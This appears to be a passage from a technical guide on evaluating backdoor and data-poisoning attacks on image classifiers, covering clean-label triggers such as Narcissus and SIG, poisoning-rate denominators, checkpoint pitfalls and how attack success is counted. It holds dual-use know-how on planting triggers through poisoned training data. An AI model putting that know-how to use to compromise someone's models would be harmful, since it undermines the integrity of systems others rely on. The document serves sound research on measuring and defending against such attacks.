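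The reported traffic-sign success rates are averages over the seven classes that were easiest to attack, out of the 15 non-target classes. Averaging over all 15 should give a lower figure for the same model.

### Narcissus: an optimised pattern

Narcissus uses a surrogate model to optimise a trigger pattern that pushes images towards the target class, within a limit on how far any pixel may change. The attacker adds this pattern to correctly labelled target-class images, and the victim's model learns to rely on it as a strong feature of that class. The attacker needs examples from the target class but not the rest of the victim's training data.

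The pattern depends on the surrogate, its training data, the target class and the pixel limit, so the experimenter has to save the pattern for testing, as with a WaNet warping field. Abad and colleagues list the trigger as sample-specific, but that term, as used here, excludes a single pattern optimised for the whole target class. An experimenter should check whether the code saves one pattern or computes one for each image.

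*Narcissus* (2022) reports that altering 0.05% of the training data or less was enough for its attack to work, with a success rate 30 to 64 times higher than those of earlier clean-label attacks. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, where the ratio was 64 the earlier attack succeeded less than 1.6% of the time, so it had essentially failed. On CIFAR-10, 0.05% is 25 images, whereas the label-consistent attack needed about 75 to work on half the classes. The comparison supports the claim that Narcissus needs fewer images, but it doesn't show how the attacks compare when each has enough.

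### What a clean-label poisoning rate means

Clean-label papers often give the poisoning rate as a share of the target class. Multiplying that rate by the class's share of the training images gives the poisoning rate for the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Images per class | Whole class as a share of the dataset | "1%" of the dataset | "10%" of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 images, 10% of the class | 500 images |
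| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1% | 500 images, the whole class | 50 images |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 0.5% | Impossible | 50 images |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1,300 | About 0.1% | Impossible | About 130 images |

On CIFAR-10, "10% poisoned" can mean 500 images or all 5,000 in the target class, depending on whether the paper reports a percentage of that class or of the whole dataset. Any clean-label rate above 10% must refer to the class. *HaS-Nets* (2020), for example, tests a defence against label-consistent poisoning of 25% of the target class, which is 1,250 images, or 2.5% of the dataset. The attack succeeds 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 before the defence is applied. Rates below 10% are ambiguous unless the paper states the denominator or gives a count.

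A single paper can report poisoning rates as a percentage of one class and as a percentage of the whole dataset. Turner and colleagues report their own attack at 0.4%, 1.5%, 6%, 25% and 100% of the class, but describe the 75 images in their BadNets comparison as 0.15% of the dataset, which is 1.5% of a class.

Comparing poisoning rates that have different denominators can also be misleading. Barni and colleagues conclude that SIG needs a poisoning rate about ten times that of attacks that change labels, which they say succeed at 1% to 4%. Their MNIST example poisons 30% of one digit's images, or about 3% of the training set. If the 1% to 4% refers to the whole training set, as is usual for attacks that change labels, the MNIST example falls within that range.

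When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole target class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified the clean test images of that class. On CIFAR-10, misclassifying a whole class lowers clean accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, which is hard to miss. On CIFAR-100, the drop is at most one point, about as much as ordinary variation between runs. Reporting clean accuracy for the target class separately would reveal the drop.

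The ceiling also limits the poisoning rates that benchmarks can test. In their 2025 survey of defences, Abad and colleagues tested most attacks at 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the dataset, plus a run without poison. They used three settings for Narcissus instead of five because higher rates would have needed more target-class images than exist. On ImageNet-1K, even poisoning an entire class would not reach their lowest rate. An average over "all poisoning rates" therefore covers different rates for Narcissus than for BadNets.

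A clean-label attack that poisons only the target class cannot poison 5% of CIFAR-100, because each class makes up 1% of the training set. A script set to that rate might stop with an error, poison the whole class without a warning, or take images from other classes. Counting the altered images afterwards shows which happened.

### Stronger triggers at test time

All three clean-label methods can use a stronger trigger at test time than in training, as the original Blended attack does.

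For Narcissus on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a maximum pixel change of 0.063 in training and 0.188 in testing, on a scale from 0 to 1. These equal 16 and 48 brightness levels, so the change in testing is three times as large. The difference can be even larger in the label-consistent attack, where a faint patch changes pixels by 16 levels in training and the full patch replaces them with black and white in testing. Turner and colleagues found that the full patch raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint patch achieved more than 20%.

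Barni and colleagues varied the test strength while holding the training strength at 30. The table gives their attack success rates on MNIST.

| Target digit | 20% of class poisoned, test strength 30 | 20% poisoned, test strength 80 | 30% poisoned, test strength 30 | 30% poisoned, test strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 93% | 71% | 92% |
| 4 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 90% |
| 7 | 28% | 55% | 49% | 87% |
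| 9 | 67% | 89% | 73% | 92% |

With 7 as the target and 30% of the class poisoned, two experimenters could report success rates of 49% and 87% for the same model. Success also depends on the target digit, ranging from 23% to 77% in the weakest setting. Reproducing a SIG result therefore requires knowing the target class and both strengths.

As with Blended, using the training strength for both steps will usually make the attack look weaker than published. Using the test strength for both tends to make it look stronger, because the model trains on a much more obvious trigger, but the poisoned images then exceed the attack's own limit on visibility. A defence that inspects the training data would therefore have an easier task than it would against the published attack.

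A script that strengthens the trigger should multiply the original pattern, add it to the clean test image and then clip the result. Multiplying the difference between a saved poisoned image and its clean version gives a different result wherever clipping has already cut off the pattern. Reporting attack success at both strengths requires one extra pass over the test set. Testing the trigger on a model without the backdoor is more important at the stronger setting, especially for Narcissus, whose pattern is designed to look like the target class to a network.

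### Narcissus on different datasets

Tajalli and colleagues adapted Narcissus to the BackdoorBench code and trained ResNet18 on four datasets at two poisoning rates, 0.3% and a higher one that depended on class size. The image counts here are calculated from those rates.

| Dataset | Poisoned at 0.3% | Attack success | Higher rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 150 images, 3% of the class | 98.9% | 5%, half the class | 100% |
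| CIFAR-100 | 150 images, 30% of the class | 33.1% | 0.7%, 70% of the class | 70.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 300 images, 60% of the class | 98.97% | 0.4%, 80% of the class | 98.82% |
| Imagenette | About 28 images, 3% of the class | 13.6% | 5%, about half the class | 86.1% |

The success rates at 0.3% range from 13.6% to 98.97%, but they don't rank the datasets by difficulty. On Tiny ImageNet, the measured trigger was about three times as strong as on the other datasets, with maximum pixel changes of about 0.2 in training and 0.59 in testing. This could explain why the attack did much better there than on CIFAR-100. The low Imagenette result may come from the small number of poisoned images, as with BadNets and Blended. Each rate comes from a single run, so small differences, such as the one between the two Tiny ImageNet rates, mean little.

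In the survey by Abad and colleagues, Narcissus reached average success rates of 47% to 84% on CIFAR-100, depending on the network. The 84% average, on ResNet-18, is well above the 33.1% that Tajalli and colleagues measured at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but the survey's lowest non-zero poisoning rate was 0.5%, which equals half of a CIFAR-100 class.

In the survey, Narcissus failed on MNIST with all four networks, and its average success was below 0.2%. Abad and colleagues note the failure without explaining it. One possible cause is clipping, because a black background cannot get darker and so loses the negative half of any pattern. Another is that digits are so easy to recognise that the model gains little from an extra feature. Clean-label attacks can still work on MNIST, as the SIG ramp did with 30% of a class poisoned.

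Success on ImageNet-1K was also below 2% with every network. The class-size ceiling does not fully explain this, because *Narcissus* gives 0.05% of the dataset as a sufficient poisoning rate, which is only about half a class. The pattern, the surrogate or the training settings may not have suited the larger images. Separating these causes would require the saved pattern and a run at several test strengths.

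## Training the model and using saved checkpoints

Two experimenters with identical poisoned datasets can produce different models, because the network and the training settings also affect the backdoor. Using a saved checkpoint avoids retraining, but the weights only work in the network they came from, with images prepared in the same way.

### The network

"ResNet-18" can refer to several networks. The standard version applies each convolution before its batch normalisation and activation, whereas PreAct-ResNet-18 applies it after them. The original WaNet code uses PreAct-ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. *FeatureRE*, the code for Wang, Mei and colleagues' (2022) backdoor detector, includes a command that trains WaNet on CIFAR-10 with the standard ResNet-18.

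The first layer of ResNet-18 also varies between implementations. The original, designed for photographs 224 pixels wide, starts with 7 by 7 filters that move two pixels at a time, followed by a pooling step that halves the image again. These steps shrink a CIFAR-10 image to 8 by 8 before the main part of the network, and a 3 by 3 patch is smaller than one cell of that grid. Versions for small images, including the one in *FeatureRE*, use 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time and omit the pooling step, so the image stays at 32 by 32. Using the large-image version on CIFAR-10 usually lowers clean accuracy by several points.

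Changing the type of network can matter far more. Tajalli and colleagues ran their attacks on ResNet18, on VGG16 (an older convolutional network) and on ViT-Small, a transformer that cuts the image into squares and compares them with each other. The table gives clean accuracy without poison, then attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The ResNet18 figures are from the runs at a 5% poisoning rate.

| | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
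|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no poison | 94.7% | 93.5% | 80.6% |
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Adap-Blend (Blended, made harder to detect) | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |

BppAttack has essentially no effect on ViT-Small. Its attack success rate is 3.5%, and a model that misclassifies a fifth of its test images would put about 2% of the other classes' images in the target class by mistake. On ResNet18, the attack looks as strong as BadNets.

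Small triggers may help explain why BppAttack and WaNet failed on ViT-Small, but they can't be the only reason. By mean squared error, these attacks have the two smallest triggers in the study on CIFAR-10, yet Grond's trigger is only slightly larger than WaNet's, and Grond reached 100% on ViT-Small. The training settings may also have suited the transformer poorly. Its clean accuracy of 80.6% is low for this type of network, which suggests that the team trained it from scratch. BppAttack and WaNet both let the attacker run the training, so an attacker could look for settings that work better. Their failure on this ViT-Small is therefore only weak evidence that transformers in general resist them.

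The network also affects how much an attack lowers clean accuracy. WaNet lowered it by 1.3 points on ResNet18 and 4.6 points on VGG16. Someone who reproduced the attack on VGG16 and compared the drop with the ResNet18 figure might wrongly suspect a bug.

### Optimiser, schedule and trainable layers

The optimiser is the rule that updates the weights at each training step. In their 2023 study of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues normally used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 for 20 epochs. For VGG on Tiny ImageNet, Adam reached only about 37% accuracy, so they switched to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and got about 72%.

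This means that a comparison of VGG with the other networks on Tiny ImageNet is partly a comparison of optimisers. The result doesn't show that SGD is generally better, because the team's usual settings gave 84% for ResNet and 70% for GoogLeNet on the same dataset, and a lower learning rate might also have fixed the VGG run. The team doesn't report the attack success rate for the failed Adam run, so the effect on the backdoor is unknown.

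The choice of trainable layers in transfer learning can have an effect of similar size. When Abad and colleagues unfroze some of AlexNet's feature layers to make the backdoor work, clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from about 46% to 21.7%. They also left the batch normalisation layers trainable in the other three networks, a detail readers could easily miss in a description such as "we trained only the last layer".

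"Trained with SGD" is also an incomplete description. The WaNet code uses SGD with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005, and lowers the learning rate at set epochs. These epochs have to change if the length of training changes. For example, if a recipe runs for 400 epochs and cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100, 200 and 300, a 100-epoch run with the same schedule will train at the starting rate throughout. The model will probably be less accurate, and its scores will vary more from one epoch to the next.

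Augmentation also needs an exact record, because random crops and flips can nearly disable some clean-label attacks. The data loader in *FeatureRE* adds random crops and rotations only if the user switches them on, and flips only CIFAR-10 images. Leaving flips out for GTSRB makes sense because a mirrored traffic sign can have a different meaning, but "standard augmentation" would then describe two different recipes.

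### Which epoch to save

Training produces a slightly different model after every epoch, and the experimenter has to choose one. Common choices are the model from the last epoch, the one with the best clean accuracy, or the one with the highest attack success rate.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test results inflates those results, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. For example, if attack success over the last 50 epochs varies independently and roughly normally around 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of the 50 scores will average about 71%. Clean accuracy usually varies much less. If its standard deviation is 0.15 points, picking the best epoch adds only about 0.3 points.

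Choosing the best epoch for every attack inflates the results of weak or unstable attacks most. BadNets at 100% can't gain anything, while an attack at 60% might gain 11 points, so this choice also makes the attacks look more alike than they are.

Choosing the checkpoint by attack success also conflicts with some threat models. It is realistic if the attacker runs the training and can release whichever checkpoint works best. In a data-poisoning attack, however, the attacker only supplies data, and the victim picks the checkpoint without knowing the trigger, so using the last epoch or the one with the best clean accuracy is more realistic. Experimenters who want to pick the best epoch can use separate validation images instead of the test set.

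The original WaNet training code appears to have compared scores across epochs and kept track of the best. The evaluation script has what looks like a remnant of that code, a branch that prints the current clean accuracy and attack success next to the "best" value of each. The branch runs only when the user sets the share of cover samples to zero, and the script then stops with an error because it never defines the best values. Selecting the best checkpoint probably inflated the published attack success of 99.55% only slightly, if at all, because the eight models in the WaNet stability test averaged 99.40%. However, the same code may have selected those checkpoints too.

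The front page of BackdoorBench does not specify which epoch its saved models come from, but you can find out from the training script. If the script saves the model after the training loop and doesn't restore earlier weights first, the file contains the weights from the last epoch. Some projects save both the latest and the best checkpoint. The original SSBA code, for example, writes them to separate files, so "the SSBA checkpoint" could mean either.

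### What to save with the weights

A file of weights is not enough to repeat a measurement. Most of the other items are small.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Network code and input size | The weights may load into a slightly different network |
| Normalisation values | Clean accuracy drops |
| Class order | Correct predictions count as errors |
| Target class and label rule | A working attack can score close to zero |
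| Trigger file, warping field or generator | Nobody can add the trigger to new images |
| Poison index | Nobody can score a defence that searches the training data |
| Seed, epoch and rule for choosing it | Nobody can repeat the run or tell whether the scores are the best of many |
| Code and library versions | A changed default can alter the trigger or the images |
| Clean accuracy and attack success rate | The user has nothing to check the loaded model against |

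The WaNet checkpoint contains the classifier and the warping field, and the evaluation script loads them together. The strength of the warp, the target class and the image size come from the script's settings. If these differ from the settings used in training, the script can create the wrong trigger even with the right field.

With the warp strength s set to 0.5, the script moves the control points by about a quarter of a pixel on average. This is because it divides the field by the image height, but the sampling coordinates span two units, from −1 to 1. If new code treats s as a distance in pixels, its warp will be about twice as strong as the one the published classifier learned.

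Class numbers can change when code assigns them from folder names. The GTSRB folders have names such as 00002 and 00010, which sort correctly. If someone shortens them to 2 and 10, a loader that sorts names as text puts 10 straight after 1, and class 2 becomes class 12. Only classes 0 and 1 keep their numbers. Clean accuracy falls sharply, but the attack success rate can stay near 100% if the target is class 0.

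### Loading faults

PyTorch normally stops with an error when the layer names in a checkpoint don't match those in the network. Setting `strict=False` turns off this check, so layers without a match keep their random starting weights. People use this option because names often differ for harmless reasons, such as training on several graphics cards, which can add "module." to the front of every name.

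The loader in *FeatureRE* tries four file layouts in turn. For one of them, it removes the first seven characters of every name in the checkpoint, the length of "module.". If the names lack this prefix, "conv1.weight" becomes "eight" and nothing matches. *FeatureRE* keeps the strict check on, so the user gets an error. The message comes from the last layout tried, however, and may hide the real cause. With `strict=False`, the same mistake would load no weights and the program would continue.

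A CIFAR-10 network with random weights has a clean accuracy of about 10%, so the problem is easy to notice if someone measures accuracy after loading. It is easier to miss when a fine-tuning defence starts straight after loading. The defence would train the random layers on clean images and could produce a model with moderate accuracy and no backdoor. It would then seem to have removed the backdoor, even though the backdoor was already lost when the checkpoint was loaded.

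The strict check doesn't catch every mismatch, because pooling and activation layers have no weights. If two copies of ResNet-18 differ only in a pooling step after the first layer, a checkpoint from one loads into the other without an error. The later layers then receive inputs of the wrong size, and accuracy falls.

**Evaluation mode.** As with the Input-aware generators, the output of a classifier left in training mode depends on the other images in the batch. A batch of triggered images may have quite different averages from a clean or mixed one, so attack success can shift while clean accuracy looks almost normal. Running images through the network in training mode also updates its saved averages, so a model saved afterwards will differ from the original.

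**Normalisation.** This step subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides the result by a spread. The averages and spreads must match those used in training, but they don't have to describe the dataset accurately. *FeatureRE* uses the same ones for traffic signs and faces. The red value of a white CIFAR-10 pixel is normally about 2.06 after normalisation. It is 1 if the code skips the step and about 6.35 if the code applies it twice, which can happen when both the data loader and the network include it.

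Adding a trigger after normalisation is a common mistake that can turn a white patch grey, but it doesn't affect WaNet's warp. The warp replaces each pixel with a weighted average of neighbouring ones, and rescaling the pixels before or after averaging gives the same result. The WaNet script can therefore warp images as they come from the data loader.

PyTorch checkpoints can contain Python objects that run hidden code when loaded. Since version 2.6, PyTorch loads only weights and simple data by default, so some older checkpoints now fail with an error. Turning this protection off is reasonable only if the file comes from a trusted source.

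Measuring both clean accuracy and attack success narrows down the cause.

| Fault | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer or all layers random | About 10% on CIFAR-10 | Often near 0% or near 100% | Print the names that didn't match |
| Wrong network, no error | Low | Unpredictable | Compare the layers with the original code |
| Training mode left on | Changes with the batch | Changes with the batch | Repeat with another batch size |
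| Normalisation missing or doubled | Low | Unpredictable | Print the lowest and highest pixel values |
| Class order changed | Low | Normal if the target keeps its number | Count predictions for each true class |
| Trigger in the wrong value range | Normal | Usually low | Compare a triggered image with a saved one |

A high attack success rate can be misleading on its own. A broken network often assigns nearly every image to one class, and if that is the target class, the attack seems to work perfectly. Clean accuracy of about 10% shows that the network is broken.

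### Checking a checkpoint before running a defence

A short check catches most of these faults:

1. Load the weights with the strict check on, then switch the network to evaluation mode.
2. Measure clean accuracy on the whole test set.
3. Measure attack success on the triggered images saved with the checkpoint, then on newly triggered ones.
4. Compare the results with the published clean accuracy and attack success rate, using the same counting rule.
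5. Run the defence only if both figures match.

For the CIFAR-10 WaNet checkpoint, Nguyen and Tran expect their evaluation command to reproduce the published clean accuracy (94.15%) and attack success rate (99.55%). Accuracy on the cover-style images may vary slightly because the script draws new random displacements each time. Each test image accounts for 0.01 percentage points, so a gap of more than a few hundredths of a point in clean accuracy or attack success rate needs an explanation.

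The choice of which test images to count could change the attack success rate reported for a checkpoint. The WaNet script counts all 10,000 test images, including the 1,000 that already belong to the target class. If the model assigns all 1,000 to that class, the same checkpoint could correctly be reported as having a success rate of 99.55% over all the images or 99.50% over the other 9,000.

A newly trained model doesn't have to match this closely, because repeated runs vary. The ResNet18 WaNet model from Tajalli and colleagues had 93.4% clean accuracy and 98.5% attack success at a 5% poisoning rate. These scores are lower than the published checkpoint's, but that isn't evidence of a fault, because the checkpoint uses a different network and the original attack puts the trigger on about 10% of the images in each epoch.

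Skipping the check can make any defence look effective. If a trigger in the wrong value range reduces attack success to 3% before the defence starts, it will probably still be about 3% afterwards. If a results table gives only the final figure, readers would credit the defence with stopping the attack. The same problem arises with WaNet on ViT-Small, where attack success is only 22.1% before any defence.

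### The BackdoorBench model zoo

The BackdoorBench website has a model zoo, a collection of trained models that anyone can download. Wu and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that it includes all the models in their evaluations. According to the project's front page, the zip files for attacks such as WaNet and Input-aware contain the model, its poisoned training and test data, and an extra set of "cross mode" images.

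The function `load_attack_result` loads the model and both poisoned datasets. With these files, a user can run the check on the saved images and then test a defence that needs the poisoned training set. The cross-mode images should also let the user test whether a WaNet or Input-aware model ignores the triggers it is supposed to ignore. The project's clean models, which are a separate download, can serve as the baseline.

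The zoo's listed contents don't include the WaNet warping field or the Input-aware generators, so a user can recompute attack success on the saved images but may be unable to add the trigger to new ones. The supported networks include PreAct-ResNet18, two versions of VGG19 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but not the standard ResNet-18. The download link has failed at least once and the project had to replace it, so anyone who relies on a checkpoint should keep a copy and record its hash.

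The image size for CIFAR-100 needs checking before use. The 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues lists it as 64 by 64 pixels, although the dataset's images are 32 by 32. This may be an error in the paper, or the code may enlarge the images. If the saved poisoned images are 64 pixels wide, the code enlarged them. If they are 32 pixels wide, a later step could still resize them. In that case, the user has to read the size setting and transformations in the code version that produced the model.

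Some networks would fail immediately on images of the wrong size. In the *FeatureRE* version of ResNet-18, a 64 by 64 image produces 2,048 values, but the last layer accepts only 512, so the program stops with an error. Networks that average over the whole image before the last layer accept both sizes, so lower accuracy may be the only sign of a mismatch. A 3 by 3 trigger would also cover only a quarter of the share of the larger image that it covers in the smaller one.

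## Measuring attack success

Clean accuracy, attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy are simple fractions, but papers and codebases disagree about which images belong in them. For an attack with one target class t, let y be an image's true class, T(x) the image x with the trigger added, and f the class that the model outputs. Then:

- Clean accuracy = (test images with f(x) = y) / (all test images)
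- ASR = (test images with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) / (test images with y ≠ t)
- Robust accuracy = (test images with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = y) / (test images with y ≠ t)

In the running example, clean accuracy covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The other two rates cover the 9,000 that aren't airplanes.

None of these rates is enough alone. If a defence damages a network so badly that it labels every image "frog", ASR drops to 0%, the best possible score, while clean accuracy drops to 10%. Abad and colleagues surveyed defences and found that about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

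Robust accuracy measures how often the model assigns triggered images to their correct class. Suppose that after a defence the model labels 90 of the 9,000 triggered images "airplane", gets 7,200 right and puts 1,710 in other wrong classes. ASR is 1%, but robust accuracy is only 80%. If clean accuracy is 94%, the trigger still causes many mistakes, although it rarely produces the attacker's target class.

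Robust accuracy is easier to interpret next to clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues observed that, after a defence, the sum of ASR and robust accuracy fell further below 100% on datasets with more classes, and concluded that the correct class is harder to recover when there are more candidates. Part of that shortfall is ordinary error, because their PreAct-ResNet18 misclassified about 29% of CIFAR-100 test images and 42% of Tiny ImageNet ones even without poisoning. Ordinary error doesn't explain why the shortfall was larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, however, since the network was more accurate on GTSRB.

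### Excluding the target class

If the attack's target class is "airplane", a triggered image of an airplane that the model labels "airplane" is not evidence that the backdoor works, because the model would probably have given the same label without the trigger. Counting such images as successes inflates the attack success rate (ASR), most of all when the attack fails.

A model that ignores the trigger and has 94% accuracy in every class misclassifies 540 of the 9,000 non-airplane images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it labels 60 of these images as airplanes. It also labels 940 of the 1,000 real airplanes correctly.

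| Model | ASR without the target class | ASR with the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trigger | 60 of 9,000, or 0.7% | 1,000 of 10,000, or 10% |
| Responds to half of the triggered images | 4,500 of 9,000, or 50% | 5,500 of 10,000, or 55% |
| Responds to 95% of them | 8,550 of 9,000, or 95% | 9,550 of 10,000, or 95.5% |

The last two rows assume that the model labels every triggered airplane "airplane". In general, if the target class makes up a share p of the test set and the model gives the target label to a share q of the triggered images in that class, then:

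ASR with the target class = (1 − p) × ASR without it + p × q

Including target-class images when measuring attack success hardly changes the result for a strong attack, but it can reverse a comparison between defences. Suppose one paper includes them and reports 10.4% after its defence, while another excludes them and reports 3%. If the test set has ten equal classes and the model assigns q = 94% of triggered target-class images to the target class, the first figure converts to (10.4 − 9.4) / 0.9, or about 1.1%, which is lower than the second paper's 3%. Papers rarely report q, but it usually lies between the clean accuracy for the target class and 100%, a range narrow enough for a rough conversion.

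The error from including target-class images also depends on the dataset. With those images included, a model unaffected by the trigger has an attack success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. On GTSRB, the error also depends on the target class because class sizes differ. Of the 12,630 test images, 60 are in class 0 and 750 are in class 2, so including the target class adds at most 0.5 percentage points for class 0 and 5.9 for class 2.

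Papers often don't specify whether ASR includes images from the target class. *TrojanZoo* defines ASR as the number of successful trials divided by the total, without mentioning the target class, but its results suggest that the calculation included it. One of the attacks in the paper, ESB, attaches a separate module to the network that overrides the prediction when it detects the trigger. When the trigger is faint, the module fails and the model ignores the trigger, much like the one in the worked example. With an 80% transparent trigger, ESB scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, almost exactly what such a model would score with the target class included.

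If that reading is right, it also changes what some of their other figures mean. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, six attacks with a faint trigger scored between 11.2% and 12.0%. After conversion, only about 1% to 3% of the images from other classes reached the target class, so these attacks were even weaker than they appear. The team also reported that BadNets fell from 72.4% on CIFAR-10 to 64.5% on CIFAR-100, and attributed the drop to the larger number of classes. If q is close to 100%, the converted rates are about 69.3% and 64.1%, so roughly a third of the drop would come from the counting method.

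Abad and colleagues define ASR as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, which also doesn't specify whether to include images from the target class. In the survey's MNIST tests, the defences NAD and PDB reduced ASR to about 10–18% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. If the code included the target class, 10% would mean that the defence had removed the backdoor. If it excluded that class, the model would still be assigning one triggered digit in ten to the attacker's class. Readers could tell whether the class was included from the number of images in each triggered test set.

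### Checking the sum

If a script excludes images from the target class, ASR and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 100%, because no image can be classified as both its true class and a different target class. Wu and colleagues state this limit for BackdoorBench. Their definition of ASR doesn't mention excluding those images, but the limit is only guaranteed if they do.

For the model that ignores the trigger, the rates of attack success and correct prediction should add up to 0.7% + 94% = 94.7%. Including the target class raises the sum to 10% + 94% = 104%, because 940 airplanes count as both attack successes and correct predictions. Readers can therefore sometimes spot the mistake in a published table that contains both rates, without running any code.

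A sum below 100% doesn't prove that the script is correct. On CIFAR-10, including the target class pushes the sum above 100% only if the model assigns fewer than about 11% of triggered images from other classes to a class that is neither their true class nor the target. On CIFAR-100, the limit is about 1%. If the target class is included, a CIFAR-100 model that has 71% accuracy and ignores the trigger would have a sum of about 72%, so the check would miss the error.

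A sum of ASR and robust accuracy far above 110% on CIFAR-10 points to a different bug. Poisoning code usually replaces an image's label with the target class. If the script uses that new label to compute robust accuracy, robust accuracy will equal ASR, and the two will add up to 200% for a perfect attack. The script needs the original labels to compute robust accuracy and to decide which images to exclude.

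### The response of a model without a backdoor

Optimised patches, amplified Narcissus patterns and overlays strong enough to hide the object can cause even a model trained without poison to assign images to the target class. The untrained response measures this effect as the share of triggered images from other classes that such a model assigns to the target class.

The clean model needs the same architecture, preprocessing and training settings as the backdoored one. Running ordinary and triggered images through both models gives four rates, shown here with invented numbers. Each rate is the share of non-airplane images that a model labels "airplane".

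| | Ordinary images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clean data | 0.7% | 30% |
| Backdoored model | 0.8% | 95% |

The backdoored model's attack success rate (ASR) is 95%, but poisoning accounts for only 65 percentage points of it. The left-hand column shows whether poisoning has made the model favour the target class even without a trigger.

The untrained response also sets a realistic goal for a defence. In this example, a defence that reduces ASR to 30% has returned the model to the level of one that never had a backdoor. Lowering it further would require making the network resistant to the pattern itself, which is a different task. The clean model's robust accuracy also sets a realistic goal. If an overlay hides so much of each photograph that even a clean model classifies only 60% correctly, a defended model that reaches 58% has recovered almost completely.

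Even a harmless trigger has an untrained response above zero, because every model makes mistakes. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compares its clean-label attack with the label-consistent attack, using 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images for each. Its own attack had a success rate of 35.28%, and the label-consistent attack had 0.85%. The paper's clean ResNet-18 had an accuracy of about 92%, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would put about 0.9% of the images from any class into a given wrong class. The label-consistent attack therefore shows no sign of having worked, and the ratio of 41 between the two rates means very little.

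An optimised pattern can cause more errors in one network than in another, so testing it on one clean model may not be enough. Training a few clean models with different seeds shows how much the response varies.

### Other label rules

Not every attack has a single target class. Let m(y) be the label that the attacker wants for triggered images of class y. The ASR formula then becomes:

ASR = (images with m(y) ≠ y and f(T(x)) = m(y)) / (images with m(y) ≠ y)

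With one target class, m(y) is always t and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The formula with m(y) also covers attacks that divide the classes into groups and give each group its own target. For an attack limited to certain source classes, the count includes only those classes.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images that count | Success means |
|---|---|---|
| One target class | 9,000 outside that class | The model outputs the target class |
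| Every class shifted by one | All 10,000 | The model outputs the next class |
| One source class | 1,000 from the source class | The model outputs the target class |
| One particular image | One per trial | The model outputs the attacker's class for that image |

When an attack shifts every class by one, every image counts towards ASR, because the attacker wants to change the prediction for every class. As with the BadNets digits, ASR rarely rises much above clean accuracy. An ASR of 92% is therefore close to the maximum for a model with 94% clean accuracy, whereas an attack with one target class could score clearly higher. Averaging ASR over both types of attack would make the shifting attack look weaker than it is.

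**One source class.** Suppose the attacker wants the trigger to make the model label trucks, but no other class, as "airplane". If the model labels 950 of the 1,000 triggered trucks "airplane", ASR is 95%. The experimenter should also report how often the trigger works on the other eight classes, since the attack isn't meant to affect them. If the model labels 240 of their 8,000 triggered images "airplane", the rate is 3%, and the backdoor is specific to trucks.

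Combining these groups would give 1,190 successes out of 9,000 images, or 13%, which would make a successful attack look like a failure. Reporting only the 95% would also be misleading, because an ordinary backdoor that works on every class would reach 95% on trucks too.

**Confidence thresholds.** A script may also require the model to be confident. Chen and colleagues, for example, counted a face as a success only if its probability was above 0.85. Pang and colleagues instead report ASR alongside the model's average confidence in the target class over the successful images. With a fully visible trigger on their ImageNet subset, ESB had an ASR of 100% and an average confidence of 0.50. With that average, at most 59% of the images could have exceeded 0.85, so a 0.85 threshold would have cut the success rate by at least 41 percentage points.

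### Poisoning aimed at one image

A triggerless attack aims at one chosen image, so a single trained model produces a single yes or no. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the whole attack with different images and report the share of trials that succeed:

Success rate = (trials in which the model gives the chosen image the attacker's class) / (all trials)

Schwarzschild and colleagues also used this measure for backdoor attacks. In each of 100 trials, they drew an image and a class to poison at random, then added the patch to that image. An ASR of 69% in their results means that the attack worked in 69 of the 100 trials, each of which used one patched image. In most other backdoor papers, it would mean that one trained model, or several on average, misclassified 69% of a large triggered test set.

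Souri and colleagues use both kinds of measure. Their "Poison Success" is the share of cases in which the model assigns a chosen image to the attacker's class, averaged over 10 randomly selected pairs of an image and a class to poison. Their "Attack Success Rate" is the share of triggered test images from one class that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended, averaged over 10 trials with different pairs of classes. With 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, their method scored 70% on the first measure and 47.71% on the second. The first figure counts individual chosen images and the second is an average over whole classes, so the gap doesn't show that triggerless poisoning is easier than planting a backdoor.

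Studies can report similar success rates even when they measure success differently. For the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, Schwarzschild and colleagues reported a success rate of 1.00%, and Souri and colleagues reported 0.98%. The 1.00% comes from 3 successes in 300 trials, 100 on each of three networks, with 500 poisoned images. The 0.98% is the average of class-wide rates from 10 trials with 50 poisoned images. The two studies also used different patch sizes and limits on the pixel changes. The similar rates therefore show little more than that the attack failed in both studies.

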